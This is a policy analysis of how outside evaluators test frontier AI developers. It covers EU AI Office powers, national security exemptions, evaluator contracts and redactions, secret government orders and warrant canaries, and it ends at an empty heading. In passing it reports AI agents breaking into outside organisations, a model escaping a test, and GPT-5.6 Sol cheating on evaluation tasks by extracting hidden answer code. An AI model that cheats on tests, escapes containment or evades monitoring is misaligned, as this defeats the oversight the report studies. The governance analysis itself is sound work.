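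According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins at outside organisations because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, as saying that the requests covered "external evaluation" as well as security. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

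Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, which no court has ruled on. The Commission's summary, *Scope and objectives*, states that research and development before a model's release fall outside the Act. A developer could cite this to argue that the Act does not cover the escape. The Commission could reply that a break-in at another company is no longer just research, and that developers must manage the risks of their most powerful models throughout development.

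When the office evaluates a model, it can ask for far more access than an ordinary customer has. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, and allows "all levels of access granted to employees". The developer must remove any "technical or other constraints" that would seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer cannot see the tests. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence suggests a breach of the Act.

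The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work, including members of its 60-person Scientific Panel. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This sensible precaution counts against METR and Apollo Research, which gained much of their experience through agreements with developers, although the regulation does not automatically exclude them. Few others have tested the most capable models, and Christoph warns that the office's own specialist unit is small.

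### External evaluation under the Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to hiring outside evaluators, which the AI Act does not directly require. The code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show how they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Meta refused, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

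Signatories must test their most powerful models and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says external evaluation is not required if the company has already shown that a model is as safe as an earlier one, or cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must receive adequate access, which can include the model's chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

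The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, could argue that it qualifies because Anthropic's fees are a small part of its revenue, but a small firm with one large client could not. The developer still chooses the evaluator and need not publish the evaluator's report. Where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, the developer must publish only a summary of its own risk report, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still considers these summaries a significant improvement, because several companies had published no safety framework.

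Experts appointed by the Commission have better access but less freedom to publish. Article 78 of the Act requires everyone involved in enforcing it to protect trade secrets and source code, and the regulation also binds experts to professional secrecy under the EU treaties, even after their work ends. These rules also cover classified information and national security interests. They allow the authorities to issue warnings and to share information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements. The Commission therefore decides what the public learns, whereas METR could publish its own conclusions about Anthropic.

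### The national security exclusion

The AI Act does not affect the member states' responsibility for national security. Article 2(3) also excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even when a private company runs them. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation, which relies partly on the EU treaties. The treaties make national security each state's sole responsibility, and the member states had never agreed to let the Commission inspect their military software.

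The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a developer sells a model to the public and also to an army, the public version remains under the Act, but a separate version for the army alone does not. The AI Office could therefore inspect only the public version. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that companies serving both markets may build two systems for this reason, though that might not be profitable.

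She also argues that the exclusion conflicts with decisions of the EU's Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telecoms data, the court held that EU law stops applying only when a state acts on its own. If the state orders a private company to help, EU law on privacy and fundamental rights still applies, and judges can review the order. On that reasoning, a government could not escape EU law just by calling its demand to a developer a matter of national security. The court has not yet applied this reasoning to the AI Act, and could do so only if a company challenged an order.

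### France as an example

France is home to Mistral, the best-known European developer, and gives its government strong powers to obtain communications. The prime minister authorises each use of a surveillance technique, usually for up to four months, after consulting an independent commission that includes judges and members of parliament. If the prime minister overrules the commission, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, must rule within 24 hours. Surveillance normally cannot start until the court rules, but the prime minister can order an immediate start in urgent cases.

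The permitted purposes include preventing terrorism and protecting France's "major" economic, industrial and scientific interests. The government can require telecoms operators and hosting services to supply data about users, and an encryption provider must hand over the means to decrypt messages within 72 hours unless it can show that it cannot. Refusing can bring two years in prison and a fine of €150,000. Anyone who helps carry out surveillance and reveals it faces up to a year in prison, or longer if the information is classified.

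A chatbot that stores its users' conversations may count as a hosting service, although no published French ruling appears to have decided this. These powers would let the agencies obtain a suspect's prompts but would not clearly let them redesign a model. In March 2025 the National Assembly rejected a proposal to make encrypted messaging services build in access for investigators. The government can also requisition companies' goods and services when the country faces a serious threat, but it does this by decree, which is harder to keep secret than an order to one company.

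French judges have only partly accepted the EU court's limits. In 2021 the Council of State applied *La Quadrature du Net* but allowed the government to keep requiring operators to store everyone's connection data because of the terrorist threat. It also required regular reviews of that threat and stronger control over the prime minister's decisions, which led to the 24-hour procedure. Another member state's court might have decided differently, so a developer with offices in several EU countries cannot assume that the same demand is lawful in all of them.

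France's institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, is close to the security services. The government created it in 2025 and put it under the joint direction of the economy ministry's enterprise department and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which also oversees France's system for protecting classified information. Like UK AISI, INESIA therefore gains expertise but loses some independence.

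### One evaluator under two laws

Suppose hackers use an American developer's model to shut down part of a European power grid. The developer has signed the Code of Practice, and the Commission appoints an evaluator with offices in Brussels and San Francisco to investigate the model. Meanwhile, the FBI sends the developer a national security letter demanding the account holder's details, with a gag order. The developer leaves the account open for three weeks because closing it would warn the hackers. With the FBI's permission, it explains this to the evaluator's lead investigator, and the gag order then binds her too.

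1. The European duties come first in time. Under the Code, the developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. The evaluator's duty is separate. It must keep the sensitive information it receives through its appointment available to the Commission.

2. The American ban covers the existence and contents of the FBI's letter. It does not cover the attack itself, the model's part in it or any weakness in the safeguards. The evaluator can report all of those and obey both laws.

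3. The conflict is over why the account stayed open. If the investigator leaves out the reason, the Commission may conclude that the developer's monitoring failed. If she gives it, she reveals the letter.

4. European law gives her no clear excuse for silence. The Code lets a developer redact an incident report only to comply with "other Union law", which does not include an American gag order. The EU's confidentiality rules protect information after the Commission has received it, so they are not a reason to withhold it. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered a related conflict, in which a German telecoms company had cut off an Iranian bank, allegedly to comply with US sanctions that EU law told it to ignore. The judges upheld the EU rule but said that national courts must consider whether enforcing it would harm the company disproportionately. The investigator could ask for similar leniency,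 with no guarantee of getting it.

5. American law makes no exception for a European regulator. The investigator can ask the FBI for permission to tell named Commission officials in confidence. The developer can also object to the gag order, but the government then has 30 days just to apply to a court, long after the first incident report is due.

6. The penalties are unequal. The AI Act's fines apply to developers, so the main risk to the evaluator in Europe is that the Commission ends its appointment. In the United States, a court could punish the investigator for contempt, and she could go to prison if she broke the ban in order to obstruct the FBI. She would probably obey the American law. Her safest course is to report everything outside the ban, draw no conclusion about the open account and ask the FBI to let her tell the Commission.

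If the developer were Chinese, step 2 would leave her much less to report. China's Data Security Law restricts the data itself, so she would need official approval before giving the AI Office any records stored in China, and officials might also classify her findings. If the weights were free to download, her colleagues in Brussels could test whether the model could carry out the attack without anything else from China. They would still need the developer's logs to see what the hackers had asked it to do.

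## What evaluators' contracts let them say, and what a secret order would change

Even when no government is involved, an evaluator's contract with the developer limits what the evaluator can publish. Developers offered evaluators noticeably better terms in the second half of 2026. None of the published terms appears to cover a secret government order, which could stop an evaluator from explaining a gap in its findings or even admitting that the gap exists.

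### From approval to limited redaction

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. According to METR, both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. But that understanding was informal, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

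The agreement did not stop METR from publishing an awkward result. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR normally estimates the length of task, in human working hours, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR considered neither figure reliable.

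Anthropic had similar control over a review of its August risk report that METR published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators on 15 October.

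Under the new terms, six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. It encourages staff to tell the METR team anything else they would tell a colleague who works on alignment, the problem of making models act as people intend. The rest of METR is not allowed to see the team's work.

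Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes. It can remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, and it makes the final decision on what belongs in them. METR can publish its opinion of a redaction and state how much access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights, and those at the lowest of its three levels still need its approval to publish.

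OpenAI's November agreements with its four embedded assessors are broadly similar. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Work | Can the developer stop publication? | What can the developer remove? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, if it relies on non-public information | Non-public information and conclusions that depend on it |
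| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, 20 October 2026 | Yes | Any part |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | No | Information in agreed categories |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, from November 2026 | No, but it can request a delay | Confidential information |

### No published term for government orders

The contracts are private, but none of the published descriptions appears to mention government orders. Confidentiality agreements usually let the recipient hand over confidential material when the law requires it, after warning the owner if the law allows. METR's agreement with OpenAI may have included such a clause, since METR called the agreement standard. The clause would protect METR from a claim for breach of contract if it had to hand over OpenAI's material, but METR couldn't warn OpenAI if a gag order forbade it.

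That clause would also cover only demands made to the evaluator. No published term requires a developer to tell its evaluators that it has received an order, or even that the law prevents it from answering a question. A contract cannot override a gag order, but it could require the developer to tell evaluators whatever the law permits and to ask the government for permission to tell them more.

Even without a gag order, Anthropic could use its exclusions for customer data and privileged legal advice to withhold the paperwork for many government orders from METR. National security letters and surveillance orders usually concern customers, and a company's lawyers normally handle them.

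The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of September 2026, does not seem to fill this gap. Anthropic, a signatory, describes it as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could keep the pledge as described and still keep the right to block anything its auditor or evaluator writes. Anthropic does not mention any promise by the government to let evaluators publish freely.

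Anthropic plans its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the target date as 15 December. The proposal could cover how evaluators should deal with secret orders, though Anthropic has not said it will.

### METR's assessment of 5 November

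METR's largest study of a single developer shows how much commercial redaction can remove without a government order. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic gave METR access from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and it interviewed researchers. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and it was not given the chance.

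Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The team subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

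The benchmark calculations were only part of the evidence, and Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it could not easily describe some of the removed material without revealing it. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who saw it might reasonably have reached a different estimate.

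Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its policy on safe scaling, defended the redactions on commercial grounds but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The worry about helping competitors is plausible, and it is also a safety argument for the redactions if faster competition is dangerous. But METR said the redactions meant readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

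The assessment still gave the public new information. In August, Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate only just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could make that comparison only because it had access to the private version.

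Cotra (2026) argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that an evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute for published evidence. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on a benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. Cotra doubts that the field can develop safety standards if it must rely on judgements that outsiders cannot examine. This argument applies well to the November assessment, in which METR's staff did not all agree.

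Anthropic also had a broader right to redact in this assessment than under the terms it had announced in October. It could remove any non-public information, whereas METR's embedded team has to accept only redactions in the agreed categories. The November result is therefore weak evidence about how the newer terms will work. But Anthropic decides what fits a category, so it could get much the same result by interpreting "confidential" broadly.

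### The dispute over METR's independence

If readers must take METR's word for so much, it matters whether METR is free to disagree with the companies it examines. Gyges thinks it is not. He argues that if METR were held to the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from the work because of its staff's personal ties to people in the industry. He also points out that METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

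Gyges also objects on financial grounds that the usage credits METR accepts from developers are worth real money. He traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but says he cannot prove it.

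METR has never claimed some of the authority that Gyges says it lacks. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It also relies less on any single funder than it used to. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, a large sum for such a small organisation.

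METR's published criticism is the best evidence in its favour. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised Anthropic's evidence from a staff survey, partly because the sample was small. The October review was also severe. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards. It had seen private examples of worrying behaviour that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, and it recommended that Anthropic publish four redacted items.

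Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but let it appear. That counts in favour of both organisations, but readers see only the reviews that companies don't block. In METR's pilot study of four developers in early 2026, a company could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved its private information for publication. METR admitted that it offered this option partly because it needs good relations with companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

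On the published record, METR's judgement has been more independent than Gyges allows. He is right that METR lacks the power of a bank examiner, to which Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators. Bank examiners have legal authority to enter a bank and demand its records, while METR relies mainly on publicity. A gag order would weaken that leverage by restricting what METR could disclose.

### How a redaction statement works

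METR's main protection against hidden editing is the redaction statement it now prints at the top of its risk assessments. In it, METR discloses whether the developer used its right to remove material and whether any finding depended heavily on what was removed. The statement in the Jurkovic review was unqualified because Anthropic had removed nothing. The one in the 5 November assessment was heavily qualified.

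METR handled a case between the two in a companion review published the same day. It confirmed that the review described every redaction important to its conclusions, so a reader could discount the affected passages and still rely on the rest.

METR has to decide which removals are important enough to mention, and it admitted that the pilot study did not specifically note several interesting supporting details that companies had removed. Evaluators can reduce this problem by listing what is missing. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, who worked on it, told readers that the redactions covered details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report, and that no redaction affected METR's conclusions.

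METR also judges redactions that developers make in their own reports. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement between the two organizations. Anthropic had made five redactions and labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR had read the unredacted report and thought those labels were appropriate.

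### Why the statement may fail under a gag order

A redaction statement depends on the evaluator knowing what is missing. If a developer successfully hides an order from the evaluator, the evaluator won't write about it, so there will be nothing to redact. The evaluator will then sincerely report that there were no important redactions, and readers will trust the findings more than they should.

If the evaluator does know about the order and the gag binds it, it cannot explain a gap in its report and may not even be able to mention the gap. If it wrote that it had removed a paragraph about one developer's monitoring "for legal reasons", careful readers, including the suspect, could guess that the developer had received an order. METR guards against the same kind of inference by warning its staff that confirming they do not have access to something can reveal what they do have.

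The developer could give another reason for a redaction, such as customer privacy, and that reason might be accurate but incomplete. But METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR publish an opinion on whether a redaction was justified. An evaluator under a gag order could not honestly use that right, because its opinion would depend on the fact it has to hide.

The evaluator could also leave out the redaction statement. The US gag laws forbid revealing an order, but they do not expressly require anyone to publish a false statement. However, METR's readers now expect a statement on every assessment and would notice if one were missing. A court might treat a deliberate omission as disclosing the order.

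### A developer receives the order

A hypothetical case shows how this might happen under US law. An American developer gives an evaluator's team employee-like access for 30 days, on terms like those Anthropic gave METR. The team wants to know whether the company would notice if one of its AI agents secretly copied data to an outside computer.

On day 8, the secret FISA court orders the developer to help monitor a customer whom the FBI suspects of working for a foreign government. Three engineers write a program that copies the customer's conversations to a government computer. They exempt the program from the company's monitoring so that colleagues will not see an alert and ask about it.

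On day 9, the developer's lawyers consider what they can tell the evaluator. The order allows them to inform only the people needed to carry it out, so they ask the Justice Department for permission to tell the head of the evaluation team. Until they get an answer, they can say nothing about the order. They can remind the team that the contract already excluded access to customer data. They should not assure the team that the monitoring has not changed, because that would be a lie and the order does not require it.

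On day 15, a member of the team reads the list of programs that are exempt from monitoring and finds one with no explanation. It looks like what she came to find, a program that moves data out of the company without recorded permission. She asks the security staff, who do not know what it is. A company lawyer tells her only that it involves customer data.

On day 16, the evaluator decides what it can publish. Nobody has served it with the order or told it the order exists, so the order's secrecy terms probably do not bind it. It can draft a paragraph about an unexplained exemption. Speculating that government surveillance is the cause would be riskier, because a separate law makes it a crime for anyone to knowingly publish classified information about communications intelligence.

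On day 25, the developer reads the draft and removes the paragraph, classifying it as customer data. The evaluator disagrees, but the contract gives the developer the final decision. The evaluator can still disclose the redaction because it knows of nothing it must keep secret.

On day 30, the evaluator publishes. Readers see that the developer removed one passage it classed as customer data, and that the conclusion about monitoring partly depended on that passage. They may suspect a privacy problem, a careless engineer or a rogue AI agent, but they have no particular reason to suspect a court order.

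If the team had never read the list of exemptions, it would have reported that it found no gap in the monitoring and that the developer had made no redactions. Both statements would have been true, but readers would have believed that the monitoring was complete.

If the Justice Department had instead allowed the lawyers to tell the team's leader about the order, on condition that she kept it secret, she would know that the copying program was not a rogue agent and would judge the risk better. But she could no longer publish the paragraph about the exemption, and she would have to decide whether an honest redaction statement would reveal the order.

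### The evaluator receives the order

In a second version, the developer has received no order. On day 8, the FISA court finds probable cause that one of the evaluator's researchers is working for a foreign intelligence service. The court orders the evaluator to give the FBI continuous access to the researcher's work account, which contains confidential files from this developer and two of its competitors.

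On day 9, the evaluator's director and her lawyer read the contracts the evaluator had signed with the three developers. Each contract requires the evaluator to warn the developer before handing over confidential files, but only where the law allows a warning, and in this case it does not. The evaluator can ask the court to exclude files unrelated to the suspect's activities and ask the government for permission to warn the developers, but it has to comply in the meantime.

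On day 12, the director wants to take the researcher off the project to protect the developers' secrets. The FBI objects that this would alert him. She can still limit everyone's access to the files their own task requires. METR already restricts the outputs of unreleased models to the researchers who are testing them, so a similar rule would not look strange.

On day 20, a colleague who doesn't know about the order drafts a sentence for the report saying that the evaluator knows of no leak of the developer's information. The director cannot honestly approve it, and she cannot explain why. Her safest choice is to delete the sentence as unnecessary. A normal security incident would be easier to handle because the evaluator could announce it, as METR did in August when it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models.

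On day 30, the evaluator publishes its findings about the developer's monitoring, which the order does not affect. If the suspect ran any of the tests, the director can have another researcher repeat them and describe this as a routine check. The redaction statement lists no redactions because the developer has removed nothing. Readers see a complete report, and the three developers keep sending confidential files to an evaluator whose records the FBI is reading.

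| Who receives the order | What the evaluator knows | What it may publish | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, and the evaluator finds the exemption | That a program is exempt from monitoring, but not why | That the developer removed a passage as customer data | A qualified redaction statement |
| The developer, and the evaluator misses the exemption | Nothing | All its findings | A clean statement and a conclusion that is too confident |
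| The developer, which gets permission to tell the team's leader | The full reason | Findings that do not reveal the order | Possibly nothing unusual |
| The evaluator | That the FBI is reading its files | All its findings about the developer | A clean statement, with no sign that others have the evidence |

The second version harms developers more than readers, because the published findings are still sound. It could also harm later evaluations, because a developer that learned years afterwards that its files had reached the FBI through an evaluator would have reason to share less with the next evaluator.

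### Why the lack of known cases proves little

No case of either kind appears to have been publicly confirmed. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 disrupted outside testing, but Anthropic announced the order the same evening. The British notice to Apple was secret until it leaked, but it concerned encrypted storage. Neither case required an evaluator to publish a report while hiding an order.

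This silence is weak evidence because a gag order that works produces the same public record as no order. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10% chance that a secret order had affected a particular evaluation, and that such orders stay secret 95% of the time. Hearing nothing would lower the estimate only to about 9.5%. Companies have published only a tiny fraction of national security letters, which suggests that secrecy is often effective.

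Secret orders affecting embedded evaluation have probably been rare so far. The practice is so new that there have been few opportunities for such orders, US surveillance law fits evaluators poorly, and investigators seldom need their help. The public record would look much the same if these orders were common, so this conclusion rests on governments' likely motives and legal powers.

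## Warrant canaries and transparency reports

A warrant canary is a company's regular statement that it has received no secret order. If the company stops making the statement, readers can notice. Many companies publish transparency reports, which count the government demands they have received. US law allows them to report national security demands only in wide ranges. The leading AI developers publish such reports, but only about demands for users' data, not about orders to change or withdraw a model.

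### How a canary works

Warrant canaries are named after the birds that miners took underground because poisonous gas would sicken a canary before it harmed people. According to Just Security's *Twitter's First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question*, the first warrant canaries were signs that librarians posted, saying that the FBI had not visited and asking people to watch for the sign's removal. By 2010, the storage company rsync.net had posted a similar statement online.

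In a typical warrant canary, a company announces every six months that it has received no national security letters (NSLs). If one arrives with a gag order, the company cannot say so, but it can leave the statement out of its next report, and readers may infer that it has received one. EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* explains that a gag order binds a company only once it has received a demand, so until then it can say that it has received none.

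### Can the government compel a lie?

To keep such an order completely secret, the government would have to make the company keep publishing a statement that had become false. American courts accept forced silence much more readily than forced speech. In 1977, for example, the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not make drivers display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their licence plates. Courts have sometimes upheld compulsory statements such as health warnings on cigarettes, but EFF knows of no case in which they upheld a false one. Federal judge Robert Sack, quoted by Just Security, doubted that Galileo's case would be so infamous if the Church had only forbidden him to say that the earth moves, instead of making him deny it.

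*Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (Wexler, 2014) sets out how a company might challenge a government order to publish a canary statement. The company could argue that the government is compelling the statement because of what readers would infer from it, so a court should apply strict scrutiny and require the government to show that no milder measure would work. It could add that officials already let other companies report the orders they receive in broad numerical bands. Officials might reply that even a band can reveal a change from no orders to some.

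Wexler hoped that courts would apply stricter scrutiny to a forced lie than to a gag order. The Ninth Circuit has since applied strict scrutiny to NSL gag orders and upheld them, so a canary may no longer have that advantage. Her other argument, that judges dislike forced lies more than forced silence, can still be made.

The main objection to canaries is that removing one is itself a disclosure. The NSL statute forbids a recipient to "disclose" the demand, and people can disclose things without words. A company that sets up a code and then uses it has deliberately told its readers about the order. Schneier (2016), in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, called canaries a "high-school trick" that would not fool a judge. *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you*, by technicallyprivate, quotes Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, as saying in 2014 that every lawyer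 his team had asked said a canary would not work.

This objection is strongest when a company removes a statement from its website. A dated statement is easier to defend. "As of 1 January, we have received no orders" remains true if an order arrives in March, so the company has nothing to remove. The government would have to force the company to lie in its next statement in July. A judge might still decide that the company had planned its silence as a message.

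No American court appears to have ruled on the question. If a company receives an order, EFF advises it to ask a court for permission before letting its canary lapse. EFF also suggests waiting at least a few months after the end of each reporting period before publishing, so the court has time to decide.

Canaries are riskier in countries without the First Amendment. The Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* warns that in Australia it is illegal to drop one silently after receiving some types of warrant. A 2015 Australian law makes it an offence to disclose even the "non-existence" of a warrant for a journalist's phone and internet records. The secrecy rules for Australian technical capability notices use the same wording, but companies may publish six-monthly totals, which might let them report zero. In Britain a company may not reveal that a notice exists, and it could not rely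 on American case law about forced speech. A Chinese company would have no realistic chance of defending a canary in court. An evaluator with staff in several countries would therefore need legal advice in each.

### What readers learned when canaries lapsed

The discussion site Reddit stated in its first transparency report that it had never received an NSL, a FISA order or "any other classified request for user information". Techdirt's *Reddit's Warrant Canary On National Security Letters… Disappears* (2016) reported that this sentence was missing from the next report. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, told users that he had been advised not to comment, according to The Daily Dot. Schneier concluded that Reddit had received an NSL, but he could think of nothing useful to do with the information and noted that readers did not know whether the NSL concerned one user or millions, or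 whether Reddit was fighting it.

Riseup, an email provider for activists, had a much broader canary. The Intercept's *Something Happened to Activist Email Provider Riseup, but It Hasn't Been Compromised* (2016) reports that the canary covered secret subpoenas, requests for back doors and any disclosure of users' messages. When Riseup failed to renew it in late 2016, activists feared a threat to the whole service. Users could not be sure that the renewal was late, because earlier gaps between updates had ranged from about two months to more than four. Riseup (2017) later explained that the FBI had served it with two sealed warrants for information about two accounts in ordinary extortion cases, one of them involving ransomware. A gag order had prevented it from renewing the canary.

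Other lapses seem to have been false alarms. In September 2014 Apple stopped publishing a statement that it had received no orders under one section of the Patriot Act, but Wexler thinks Apple had probably just changed the format of its report. In 2018 a rumour spread that the storage company SpiderOak had lost its canary. A commenter on Schneier's *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died* (2018) replied that the company had taken it down for a few minutes to update it.

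Canary Watch, a project run by EFF and its partners to track warrant canaries, listed almost 70 before it closed in 2016. EFF found that companies often updated their canaries days or weeks late, moved them to new web addresses, or removed them and later restored them unchanged. These habits caused many false alarms.

A change in a product can also reveal an order. Wexler calls this "disclosure by design" and gives the example of Lavabit, a secure email service whose founder closed it after receiving secret orders for customer data. The founder said the law prevented him from explaining, and journalists soon guessed the reason. Apple's withdrawal of its strongest iCloud encryption in Britain in 2025 could have revealed the British notice, but the press had already reported it.

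### How much a lapse should change a reader's mind

The value of a canary depends heavily on how carefully companies maintain it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies have a secret order. Of these, 80 let their canaries lapse, while the other 20 keep theirs up by mistake or under pressure. If 5% of the 900 companies without an order also let their canaries lapse, that adds 45 false alarms. Then 80 of the 125 lapsed canaries, or 64%, belong to companies with an order.

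If carelessness makes 30% of the companies without an order let their canaries lapse, there are 270 false alarms.

| Invented example | Careful upkeep | Careless upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an order before checking the canary | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of an order if the canary lapses | 64% | 23% |
| Chance of an order if the canary is still up | About 2% | About 3% |

A canary that is still up is reassuring whether or not the company is careful about updating it, but a lapse is strong evidence of a secret order only if companies without orders rarely miss an update. Canary Watch's experience suggests that many companies were careless about updating their canaries.

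### What US companies may report

Before 2014 the US government treated even the number of national security demands a company received as classified. It relaxed the rule after Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, and Congress wrote a version of the new policy into law in 2015. The law, which FindLaw reproduces, gives companies under a gag order four ways to report national security letters and demands under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

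| What the company counts | How often | Width of each band | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSLs, FISA demands for content and other FISA demands, separately and with some further detail | Every six months | 1,000 | About six months for FISA, none for NSLs |
| The same three categories without the further detail | Every six months | 500 | About six months for FISA, none for NSLs |
| All demands combined | Every six months | 250 | None |
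| All demands combined | Every year | 100 | One year |

A company that reports FISA demands separately must also wait 540 days before including the first demand for a new product or service. A new version of an existing product does not count as new, so the longer delay would probably apply to a developer's first chatbot but not to each new model behind it.

Every set of bands starts at zero. A company that has received three FISA orders and no NSLs can report "0–499" for each, but it is not allowed to say that it received no NSLs. A canary about one type of demand therefore becomes legally risky once the company has received a demand of another type.

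EFF argues that a company that publishes a band such as "0–249" must have received at least one demand, because the law applies only to recipients. When the image-sharing site Pinterest changed its figure from "0" to "0–249" in 2015, EFF thought the change strongly implied that Pinterest had received one. This inference is reasonable for Pinterest, which had previously reported zero, but weaker for a company that has always used a band. According to Twitter's complaint, the government's position was that even a company with no demands could not say so. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend a band to a company that had received none.

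The FBI can let a company report a more informative range by lifting a gag order. After the FBI lifted the gag order on one national security letter from late 2015, Google changed its reported range for that period from 0–499 to 1–499, according to SecurityWeek.

### Twitter's attempt to publish exact figures

In April 2014 Twitter, now called X, sent the FBI a draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact totals, including any zeros, or narrow bands such as 1–24. The FBI replied that the figures were classified but suggested vaguer wording, such as saying that the demands affected only a tiny percentage of users. Twitter sued that October.

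The trial judge at first found the government's evidence too weak, then ruled for the government after the FBI gave her a more detailed classified explanation. Twitter's lawyer had passed a background check, but officials refused to show him this evidence because they thought he had no need to know it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023). It applied strict scrutiny and accepted that exact figures could show foreign adversaries which services to avoid and which to use. The judges said their analysis depended mainly on the classified material.

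EFF called the decision "a new low in judicial deference" to national security claims. The government's reasoning is plausible, since a spy could learn something from a service that had always reported zero. It is harder to see how the exact totals for 2013 could still help a spy ten years later, and the public cannot check the evidence that persuaded the judges. On 8 January 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*.

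The case did not settle whether the government can compel a company to repeat a canary statement that has become untrue, because Twitter had asked for permission before publishing.

### What AI developers report

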